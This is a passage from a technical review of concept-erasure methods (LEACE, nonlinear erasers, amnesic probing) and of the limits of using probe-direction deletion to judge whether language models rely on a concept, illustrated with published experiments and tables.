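With the concept coded as 0 or 1, both sides equal −0.75 in the example. The right-hand side is zero only if the task and the concept are uncorrelated or the two task classes have the same mean. If the means are the same, a linear task classifier can't beat guessing. Otherwise, C₀ and C₁ can't both be zero, so a linear probe can beat guessing within at least one task class.

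A concept can sometimes be recovered even when the edited activation is statistically independent of it. If the task label and the concept are independent coin flips and the activation records only whether they differ, the activation is independent of the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can work the concept out. He and colleagues prove that when a two-class task is correlated with the concept, any activation that is independent of the concept but still carries information about the task must contain information about the concept within at least one task class.

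In the main test's scenario, a hospital shares an image model's activations on chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The dataset has 19,237 X-rays. Of the 1,423 that show a tube, 1,253 also show a pneumothorax, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

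After LEACE, the activations still contained information beyond the diagnosis. When the attacker received both the activations and the diagnosis, and the researchers compared only patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. The diagnosis can't distinguish between these patients, so the information came from the activations. An auditor who tested the activations alone might miss this, because the best attacker that saw only the activations reached 0.804, which is below 0.886.

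Most of this leakage was nonlinear. A logistic regression given the diagnosis reached only 0.606, and part of that came from fitting the eraser on different patients. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the released activations, logistic regression reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, so the leakage that the equation makes unavoidable was small but not zero.

TC-LEACE, an alternative to LEACE, removes the concept's covariance within each task class but leaves the overall correlation in place. A linear pneumothorax detector's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE. The strongest attacker still scored 0.767 after TC-LEACE, which was no better than LEACE at stopping it. Another published method, which subtracts the overall difference between patients with and without a tube, raised an MLP attacker's within-diagnosis score above what it achieved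 on the unedited activations.

The better version depends on the purpose. A hospital that already shares diagnoses has little reason to hide what they imply about chest tubes. An employer that wants a hiring score unrelated to gender may care more about the overall correlation.

### Shrinking a direction without deleting it

Some edits only turn a concept down. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, study a filter of this kind, fitted to the covariance of activations in which a trait such as sycophancy is present. It multiplies a direction with variance λ by

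1 / (1 + α²λ)

where α sets the filter's strength. Directions with more variance shrink more, but the factor is never zero. If the filter shrinks a direction to a tenth of its size, a new linear probe can make up for this by using a weight ten times as large. The whole filter is invertible, so every linear score available before the edit is still available after it.

Across seven traits in three language models, newly trained linear probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) both before and after the filter. LEACE lowered this to 66.3%, and deleting a random direction left it at 89.3%. The researchers fitted LEACE to only 120 examples at a time, which probably explains why accuracy remained so far above 50%.

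An audit could mistake a shrunken signal for an erased one if it reused the old probe or trained a new one with a strong penalty on large weights. Even if the filter only shrinks the signal, it may change what the model does, because the later layers have fixed weights and can't rescale their inputs as a new probe can.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

An obvious response to nonlinear leakage is to transform the activations before applying linear erasure. A kernel corresponds to a list of features computed from the activation, and a quadratic kernel's list includes the product x₁x₂. In the exclusive-or example, this product is −1 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent, so a linear method can find and delete it.

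*Kernelized Concept Erasure* applies RLACE's game between a predictor and an eraser in a kernel's feature space. It then trains a separate network to produce ordinary activations whose features match the edited ones. This prevented classifiers that used the same kernel from recovering gender, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover it.

Information can still be recovered after a linear probe fails, partly because linear erasure in a feature space stops only classifiers that are linear in that space (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*). For example, if the features are x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, deleting x₁x₂ leaves x₁ and x₂, which a nonlinear classifier can multiply to recover the product.

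A cubic classifier can recover a concept that is hidden from every quadratic classifier. One example uses the eight points whose three coordinates are each 1 or −1, with the sign of x₁x₂x₃ as the concept. Within each class, every coordinate averages 0, and so does every product of two different coordinates. No quadratic classifier achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, but the product of all three coordinates always gives the class. For any chosen degree, the same construction with enough coordinates produces a concept that is hidden from polynomial classifiers of that degree.

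### Erasers that compare whole distributions

Newer methods reverse the order. They edit the activation first, then require the classes to look alike after a nonlinear transformation.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. Training reduces the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes, which is the distance between their average features under a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the classes have identical distributions. The best version applies a form of LEACE first, because the training objective alone had trouble removing strong linear signals.

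LEOPARD, keeping 125 dimensions of the GloVe word vectors, reduced an MLP's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 51.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64. LEOPARD did less well on a set of tweets labeled by dialect, as a stand-in for race. An MLP's accuracy at identifying the dialect fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, also against 50% for guessing, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier nonlinear erasers reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%.

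Obliviator, a method from Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small networks to reduce a related measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and functions of the concept. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the activation and the concept are fully independent. Obliviator also trains the networks to keep the activations related to their original values and, if labels are available, to the main task.

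Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder in which an encoder turns the activation into a code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the activation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't have to contain the concept. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the code and the concept. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code retains as much information about the activation as any code independent of the concept could.

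These papers all use nonlinear probes to test for gender information in BERT's activations on Bias in Bios. The Obliviator and autoencoder figures below come from Simai and colleagues, and the others come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
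| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing without the activation | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The autoencoder loses far less profession accuracy than the other methods at about the same level of leakage. In the setting highlighted for Llama activations, profession accuracy was 81%, but a probe still identified gender 63% of the time.

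The theorem doesn't cover this dataset because it assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept, and profession is correlated with gender. The proof also describes an ideal solution that training may not reach. He and colleagues' impossibility proof is for two-class tasks, but a code that hides gender overall and still predicts 28 professions well may also reveal gender within some of them. The gender accuracies in the table don't measure this conditional leakage.

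### Erasing along the data's own surface

*MANCE* starts from the idea that natural activations occupy a small, curved part of the space, and that edits which leave it damage other information. The method repeats these steps:

1. Train an MLP probe to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which each activation would have to move to change the probe's output fastest.
2. Find the activation's nearest neighbors among the unedited activations, and work out the main directions in which they vary.
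3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, and remove some of the activation's extent along it. The step can't exceed a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbors.

A new probe replaces the old one every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and an edit that makes the classes' covariances more similar.

The text experiments covered sycophancy, gender and safety in each of 13 language models, for 39 combinations. Leakage was the number of points by which a new MLP probe with 128 hidden units beat a majority guess. Each method was allowed to reduce accuracy on a second concept, such as profession, by at most 3 points. Under this limit, leakage averaged 18.6 points after LEACE, 4.0 after Obliviator and 0.0 after MANCE++. MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 combinations. Without its restriction to local directions,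 it left 9.8 points of leakage and met the limit in only 30 combinations.

The comparison with Obliviator is shaky because the method meets the limit in 13 of 39 combinations in one of the paper's tables and in all 39 in another. MANCE also has an advantage in this test, since it trains against MLP probes and the final score comes from another MLP. A kernel classifier or a much larger network would be a more independent check.

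Obliviator can change the size of the activations, but MANCE preserves it, so a researcher can put MANCE's edited activations back into the model and measure the effect on its outputs.

### Whether general erasure is possible

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* calls the complete removal of nonlinearly encoded concepts an open problem. Recent erasers can reduce particular MLPs' accuracy to near chance with moderate drawbacks, but the problem is still open because other predictors may still recover the concept.

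Part of the difficulty is statistical. Akbari and colleagues note that, with a finite sample, a sufficiently complicated function will appear to covary with the concept even when the two are independent, because it can respond to individual training examples. HSIC avoids this by considering only smooth functions, so in practice the method has to assume that any real dependence is smooth too. An eraser that removed every pattern in its training data would also remove patterns that occur there only by chance, while one that relies on HSIC may leave patterns too irregular for it to detect.

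*LEACE* suggests that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary, because there is evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces. The 99% gender accuracy after linear erasure shows that the activations also encode gender nonlinearly, but it doesn't show whether the network's later layers use that information.

### What a failed probe supports

When a probe fails, that is evidence that similar predictors would also fail if trained on a similar amount of data and tested on similar inputs. If a linear probe fails on the data used to fit LEACE, that is evidence only of a correct implementation, since the theorem guarantees it. On new data, the class means differ slightly again. He et al. show that, after whitening, the squared difference between them grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples used to fit the eraser. In their X-ray data, the rarest group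 had only about 100 images for 768 dimensions.

The size of the test set also limits the claim. *MANCE* tests each text probe on 2,400 examples and counts a concept as erased when accuracy is within 0.5 points of the majority rate. Near 50% accuracy, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 2 points either way, so the test can't reliably detect a 0.5-point difference.

The choice of score can change which eraser looks better. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured how many bits it takes to encode the gender labels with a probe's help, where more bits mean gender is harder to learn. On Bias in Bios, an earlier eraser called FaRM did better than LEOPARD on this measure (237 against 194 kilobits, with 50 dimensions kept) but left gender easier to predict (58.8% accuracy against 54.1%).

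Finally, the result applies only to the population tested, not to a subgroup, such as patients with one diagnosis, or to an attacker who knows the task label. One of the *MANCE* text experiments, for example, would support the claim that an MLP with 128 hidden units, trained on 7,200 labeled activations, beat a majority guess by no more than about 2 points on new examples from the same dataset. The remaining layers of a language model form a far larger network trained on far more text, and they might still recover the concept.

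## Amnesic probing: deleting a property and measuring the effect on predictions

Amnesic probing erases a concept from a model's activations and measures how the predictions change, to test whether the model's later layers use the concept. Elazar and colleagues developed the method on BERT, and researchers who repeated their experiments with better erasure methods got quite different numbers.

### The procedure

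The original experiment has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations at one layer. If it does no better than always guessing the most common label, there is nothing to erase.
2. Erase the property with INLP, stopping when a new classifier comes within one percentage point of that guess.
3. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations.
4. Compare the model's word predictions with its original ones.
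5. Repeat the comparison under two control conditions.

Step 4 uses two measures. One is accuracy, the share of words the model predicts correctly. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities before the edit, p, and after it, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the edit changes nothing. Suppose the model gives "the" 90% and "a" 10% before the edit, and 60% and 40% after it. The top choice is still "the", so accuracy stays the same, but the divergence is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25 = 0.23, using natural logarithms.

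The first control deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions, because deleting 700 of BERT's 768 dimensions would make its predictions worse whatever those dimensions contained. Only a drop in performance beyond the one this control causes is evidence that the model used the property.

The second control restores the deleted labels. Elazar and colleagues attach 32 extra numbers to each edited activation, with a different set for each label, and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the drop, and if it doesn't, INLP must have deleted something else as well. The control favors recovery, because the retrained layer receives correct labels that the original model never had. Adding the labels and retraining without any erasure raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery would mean reaching about 97% or 98%, not the original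 94%.

### Six properties in BERT

In the main experiment, BERT receives the whole sentence, including the word it has to output. The experiment edits the activations after BERT's last layer, so only the output layer, which turns an activation into word probabilities, receives the edited activations.

The six properties are a word's dependency label (its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, such as subject or object), its fine-grained part of speech, its coarse-grained part of speech, its named-entity type, if any, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

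| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After random deletion | After INLP | After INLP, labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
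| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, fine-grained and coarse-grained part of speech, and named entities all matter for word prediction. The evidence for dependency labels is weak, because deleting 738 random directions alone cut accuracy to 12%, and returning the labels didn't restore it. The evidence for the other three is stronger, because INLP lowered accuracy by 44, 28 and 9 points more than the random control did.

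Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can read but that has no measurable effect on predictions. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information raised the model's accuracy at predicting words by 0.2 points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may finish using phrase boundaries in earlier layers. This experiment couldn't detect that because it only tested the output layer.

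They also ran a version in which BERT has to predict a hidden word from its context. Accuracy before the edit was only 57%. Deleting coarse part of speech reduced it to 33%, against 55% for random directions. The losses were very uneven:

- conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%;
- determiners, such as "the", fell from 82% to 17%;
- nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

After the deletion, BERT often put a noun or verb where the sentence needed a function word, such as "rotate" in place of "and". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. I think this is the sort of error a model should make if it can no longer use part of speech, so it is better evidence than the overall drop.

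### Does a more readable property matter more?

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether deleting a property harms predictions more when probes can read that property more accurately. The rank correlation was about 0.09 (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a strong relationship.

The damage also ranks the properties in the same order as the number of deleted directions. Dependency labels lost the most directions and the most accuracy, fine part of speech came second on both, and phrase ends came last. Measuring the damage from the random control instead gives a correlation between readability and damage of about 0.58 in the same table, which isn't significant either. The phrase-boundary result shows that a readable property can have no effect on the output layer, but the correlation doesn't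 support the stronger claim that readability and use are unrelated.

### The same experiment with better erasers

Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing assumes the eraser removes the target property surgically. INLP doesn't come close to this when it deletes most of the activation. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with mean projection and LEACE, which delete about one direction per class. They covered three of the six properties, because they couldn't obtain the data for the others. These are their word accuracies, again for visible words:

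| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many directions as mean projection or LEACE | about 94% | about 94% | about 94% |

For two of the three properties, INLP now did less damage than random directions, which by the method's rule is no evidence that BERT uses them. For fine part of speech, this reverses the original result, in which INLP did far more damage than the control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this reversal to random factors in INLP's training, which affect how many rounds it needs. Their run deleted 765 directions for this property, compared with 585 in the original.

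Mean projection and LEACE give a cleaner comparison, because deleting the same number of random directions barely affects performance. Both show that the output layer uses all three properties, but the size of the effect differs. Deleting dependency labels lowers performance by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

There is no reason to expect the two edits to give the same answer, because they pass different inputs to a frozen output layer. The average cosine similarity between original and edited activations, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.92 for LEACE, 0.83 for mean projection and 0.31 for INLP.

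LEACE and mean projection hid dependency labels from a linear probe equally well, but the model lost 7 points under LEACE and 15 under mean projection. Hiding the labels this well therefore didn't require the extra 8-point loss under mean projection, or most of the 85-point loss under INLP. So the measured reliance on a concept depends partly on the erasure method.

The returned-label control supports the same conclusion. Accuracy recovered to about 97% for every property after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP, it recovered to 87% for dependency labels and 92% for fine part of speech. The size of the recovery is hard to interpret, though, because this test also changes the output layer. Before the labels are returned, accuracy in this set-up is close to zero even for edits that lower accuracy by only a few points in the main experiment.

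Each of these figures comes from a single run. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that other runs gave similar results, and the gaps between the erasers are too large for small variations to matter.

### Where part of speech has its effect

Amnesic probing can also locate a concept's effect by erasing the concept at one layer and letting the later layers run. *LEACE* reports this experiment for part of speech in BERT. Erasing part of speech with LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8, and the largest drop in accuracy came at layer 11. With INLP, the effect peaked at layer 6. INLP deleted about 20 times as many directions as LEACE, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from removing part of speech.

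Linear probes detect part of speech most accurately in layers earlier than the one where deleting it most affects the model's predictions. Jiang found the same mismatch in every pretrained model he studied.

The most important layer also depends on the task. After subtracting the random control, Elazar and colleagues had likewise found the largest effect, a loss of 41 points, at layer 11 when the word was visible in BERT's input. When the word was hidden, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. This makes sense because BERT has to determine what kind of word is missing before it can predict the word.

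After a concept is erased at one layer, other layers can still use it or compute it again. Concept scrubbing avoids this by applying LEACE at every layer in order. *LEACE* reports results for scrubbing part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. The researchers labeled the words automatically and used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test them. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at each layer.

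The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an older eraser that, unlike LEACE, ignores correlations between features. The last column is the loss from predicting each token using only its overall frequency, without context.

| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
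| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion barely changes the loss, while scrubbing part of speech at least doubles it in every model. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and notes that using SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance.

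LEACE probably leads to an overestimate too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models do worse than the frequency baseline, which ignores context completely. A predictor that had lost only part of speech, and made the best use of everything else, would do at least as well as that baseline. Some of the loss must therefore come from other information that the edits removed, or from the frozen layers being unable to adjust to the edited activations.

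The random control can't separate these causes because it matches the number of deleted directions but not how much the activations vary along them. Activations may vary far more along the directions that distinguish nouns from verbs than along random ones, in which case deleting the noun-verb directions changes the activations much more.

### Narrower concepts

Part of speech is so broad that almost any word prediction depends on it somewhat. *LEACE* calls for experiments on much narrower concepts, with checks that behavior changes as expected.

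Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, compared broad and narrow erasure in small transformers trained to translate English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, but in the test sentences they described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The researchers isolated part of the trained network by switching off other weights, and this part got about 91% of the test sentences right.

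Removing all phrase-boundary information from this subnetwork cut its accuracy almost to zero. Removing only the boundaries connected with modified indirect objects reduced accuracy much less. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork partly relies on a solution that doesn't use this grammatical information. The subnetwork may instead have recovered the missing boundaries from the phrase information that the narrower edit left in place.

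They also checked for side effects. After they removed all phrase boundaries, a linear probe on the translation subnetwork could still translate every content word correctly in 84% of sentences, compared with 88% before. Their check that the grammar was gone was less convincing. In nearly every case, a linear probe did not label every word correctly in even one sentence, but a probe could fail this test while labeling most of the words correctly.

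*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT, one layer at a time. The control was a random edit matched for energy, to avoid comparing a large edit with a small one.

Billa first measured how much closer the edit brought pairs of inputs that differ in the concept. At layer 11, erasing negation reduced the distance by about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the random edit. The effect was specific to the edit, but most of the distance remained. Linear erasure equalizes only the averages, so it doesn't make a particular sentence look like its negated version.

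The effects on behavior were mixed. Erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on an inference test from 59% to 45.7%, but the same edit slightly improved performance when averaged over the deeper layers. In another test, BERT had to fill in "not" or "never" in template sentences. Its accuracy was already 96.3% before the edit, and Billa considers the test too easy to reveal a drop. Overall, the effects were specific to the erased concept in 8 of 11 checks.

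A more direct test is whether removing negation makes a model answer as if the negation weren't there. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), researchers computed the average change that negation causes in the activation at a prompt's last token, then subtracted it from the activations for negated prompts. Doing so restored the original answer in 48.6% of cases at best. This result is much more specific than a fall in accuracy, because the output changes in the predicted direction.

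The effect grew through the middle layers and peaked around layer 25. An edit at the last token can have little effect before information about negation reaches that token, and it can't undo what earlier layers have already done with that information.

### When deleting a concept changes nothing

Timing matters even more when an experiment finds no effect. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied a task that BERT can't solve without information about whether the subject is singular or plural. They hid the main verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes", which agrees with "boy", a higher probability than "go".

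Erasing grammatical number at the noun with INLP, one layer at a time, reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, even though a linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. At the position of the hidden verb, erasure reduced accuracy only after layer 9. By that point, the information had moved from the noun to the verb.

By layer 10, BERT has already used the noun's number to predict the verb. A leftover copy is still easy to read at the noun, but deleting it has no effect. Testing only the noun at layer 10 therefore wouldn't show whether BERT uses the number.

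To trace how the information travels from the noun to the verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between positions over ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they prevented the verb's position from attending directly to the noun, but by up to 40 when they prevented every position from attending to the noun. Most of the information therefore reached the verb through other words, where an edit to the noun's later activations can't remove it.

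An edit can also have little effect because it targets the wrong directions. BERT encodes grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs, and an eraser fitted to verbs did not change accuracy when applied to nouns. An eraser fitted to both had an effect when applied to the noun but little when applied to the verb, although a single linear probe could predict number from both kinds of word.

Later layers may also restore what the edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from visible words at any of the first seven layers, new probes at later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

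A null result at one layer therefore shows only that the rest of the network could do this task without the information the eraser removed at those positions. To support a broader claim, a researcher would need to repeat the edit across layers and positions, and use a task on which losing the concept should cause visible errors. Scrubbing every layer leaves fewer places where the concept could remain, but as the Pythia results suggest, it also makes a positive result harder to interpret.

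## Why deleting one probe direction does not test whether a model needs a concept

Many researchers use a shorter version of amnesic probing. They train one probe, project its direction out of the activations and run the rest of the model. They conclude that the model needs the concept if its behavior changes a lot, and that it doesn't if its behavior barely changes. They often don't train a new probe to check whether the concept is gone.

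### A typical experiment

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests with a mildly unkind or inappropriate premise. The model asked a clarifying question 42 times and answered most of the rest directly. A probe on the activation just before the response predicted with 87% balanced accuracy whether the model would ask or answer.

The next steps used the direction given by the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 40 of 80. On 50 test requests, adding this direction raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Projecting it out at all 80 layers reduced the number of questions from 21 to 9. When the two halves of the data swapped roles, the number fell from 23 to 5. Projecting out a random direction instead left 19 and 23 questions, respectively.

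The clarifying questions clearly depend on something that varies along this direction. But the paper presents the result as a test of whether the direction is necessary, and the remaining questions show that the behavior can occur without it. Across the two halves, the model still asked a question for 12 of the 44 requests that had drawn one before the edit, but for only 2 of the other 56, so its responses still varied with the property that the edit was meant to remove. The experiment didn't include a probe refitted after the edit, so it doesn't show how much of the relevant information was left at layer 40 or at other layers, where the two groups may differ along another direction.

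### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested the shortcut on networks trained to output a known quantity at each step of a sequence. There were three tasks:

- parity, or whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even;
- permutations, or which of six possible orderings of three objects results from the moves so far;
- bracket depth, or how many brackets are currently open, up to a maximum of 10.

These tasks are useful because we already know that the network needs the concept. A network that outputs the correct parity must have information about parity.

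The main experiments used five kinds of network, each with four layers and 128-number activations. One was a transformer. The other four, the recent Mamba and Mamba-2 and the older LSTM and GRU, update a running state instead of using attention. Jiang trained each network on each task with four random seeds, for a total of 60 runs.

After one probe direction was deleted, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. When the concept was bracket depth, probe accuracy on the transformer was 1.000 before and after the deletion. A probe for several classes has several directions, and deleting all of them didn't stop a new probe from recovering the concept either.

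The effect on behavior varied by task. On bracket depth, deleting one direction cost the networks close to a third of their accuracy, even though the depth was as readable as before. On parity and permutations, the main text reports losses of at most 4.9%. By the usual reasoning, a network whose only job is to output parity doesn't need parity. (An appendix gives larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.)

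Jiang correctly attributes the recovered accuracy to the quantity surviving in directions perpendicular to the probe. Deleting a logistic regression probe's direction, like a single round of INLP, usually leaves part of the difference between the class means, which a new probe can find. The recovered accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the network stores many separate copies of the quantity.

### Deleting a whole subspace

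Jiang then used INLP to collect probe directions until a new probe fell to chance or the total reached 100. The next step was to delete all of these directions while the network ran, and to compare the damage with that from the same number of random directions. The measure of damage was

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

For example, if parity accuracy falls from 100% to 52%, the relative loss is 48/50, or 0.96. The table gives the average loss over four seeds, with the loss from deleting random directions in parentheses. For bracket depth, it gives the loss after 32 deletions, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 causes a large loss on that task (0.31 to 0.64).

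| Network | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.83 (0.04) |
| Mamba | 0.46 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.56 (0.03) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.01) |
| LSTM | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.57 (0.28) |
| GRU | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.14) |

In nine of the ten parity and permutation results, the network lost 0.78 to 0.98 of its relative accuracy, while it lost at most 0.04 under random deletion. This reverses the conclusion from the single-direction test.

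However, the larger deletion often didn't completely erase the concept either. In seven of those ten cases, some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before a new probe fell to chance. After the deletion in the LSTM, probes could still read parity with 86% accuracy on average, although the network had lost almost all of its own accuracy. Jiang argues that a large loss isn't evidence that a model needs a concept if a new probe can still read it, and the same objection applies here. As in amnesic probing, INLP may also have damaged unrelated information. LEACE would give a more precise test because it would remove only one direction for parity.

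One of the four Mamba runs on parity had the opposite result. INLP removed only 23 directions to bring a new probe down to 51.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and deleting them did not hurt the network's performance. The edit was at the last layer, so the network could get parity only from the edited activations. By the data-processing inequality, the information must still have been there in a form that the linear probe missed. A probe trained with log loss can miss a threshold that is nearly always right, and a normalization step before the output could also make hidden information usable. An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the concept, even when INLP appears to have removed it.

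The results for pretrained models are less complete. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small transformer language model, and Mamba-130M on parity and bracket depth, then deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. Only 4 of the 16 runs fell to chance. On parity, Pythia lost 0.71 and Mamba lost 0.89, while deleting random directions led to losses of 0.02 and 0.01. New probes could still read parity with 54% accuracy in Pythia and 64% in Mamba.

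Jiang calls these losses a lower bound on the loss that complete erasure would cause. I don't think that follows, because some of the damage may come from other information that INLP removed. The results also vary widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia on parity and 0.40 for the small Mamba.

Deleting a probe direction sometimes has almost no effect simply because of how the activations were scaled. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale then gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In the pretrained Mamba on parity, activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Deleting it lowered performance by 0.02%, compared with 89% for the larger deletion.

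The choice of layer can matter just as much. In the pretrained Mamba, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but deleting its direction there reduced performance by less than 1%. Deleting the probe direction four layers earlier reduced performance by 46%. A researcher who tested only the last layer would have missed this effect.

### When other features carry the same information

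In the example with two copies of one bit, the model can keep working after losing one copy. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary".

To find directions to delete, Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. For each name, at least one feature was much more active when that person was the recipient. In sentences where that name was the correct answer, deleting such a feature reduced the name's lead over the other name by about 0.7 logits. Deleting it hardly affected other sentences.

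But deleting 15 of these features together reduced the average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98% of the answers right. The features contribute to the answer, but the model doesn't need them to get it right. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed their contribution.

The 15 features account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the name could easily be present in the rest. The edit applied only to the last position at layer 9, and at least one part of layer 10 also helps copy names from earlier in the sentence. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the model used another copy already in the activation or retrieved the name again afterwards.

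### Directions that track something else

A probe direction can also follow a confound, a property that happens to accompany the concept in the probe's training examples. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (c, f). The first, c, is 1 if the model is about to be sycophantic (to tell users what they want to hear) and −1 if it isn't, and later layers use only c. The second, f, measures how formal the prompt is.

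If the sycophantic examples are also much more formal, the class means might be (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The difference between them points mostly toward formality, and projecting it out changes the first number to

c′ = 0.9c − 0.3f

On new prompts of neutral formality, where f = 0, later layers now receive 0.9 or −0.9 instead of 1 or −1, so the sycophancy may hardly change. Refitting a probe on the original examples wouldn't reveal this problem, because the two classes now have the same average there (0.9 − 0.9 = 0). To see it, the researcher would need examples in which formality isn't correlated with sycophancy.

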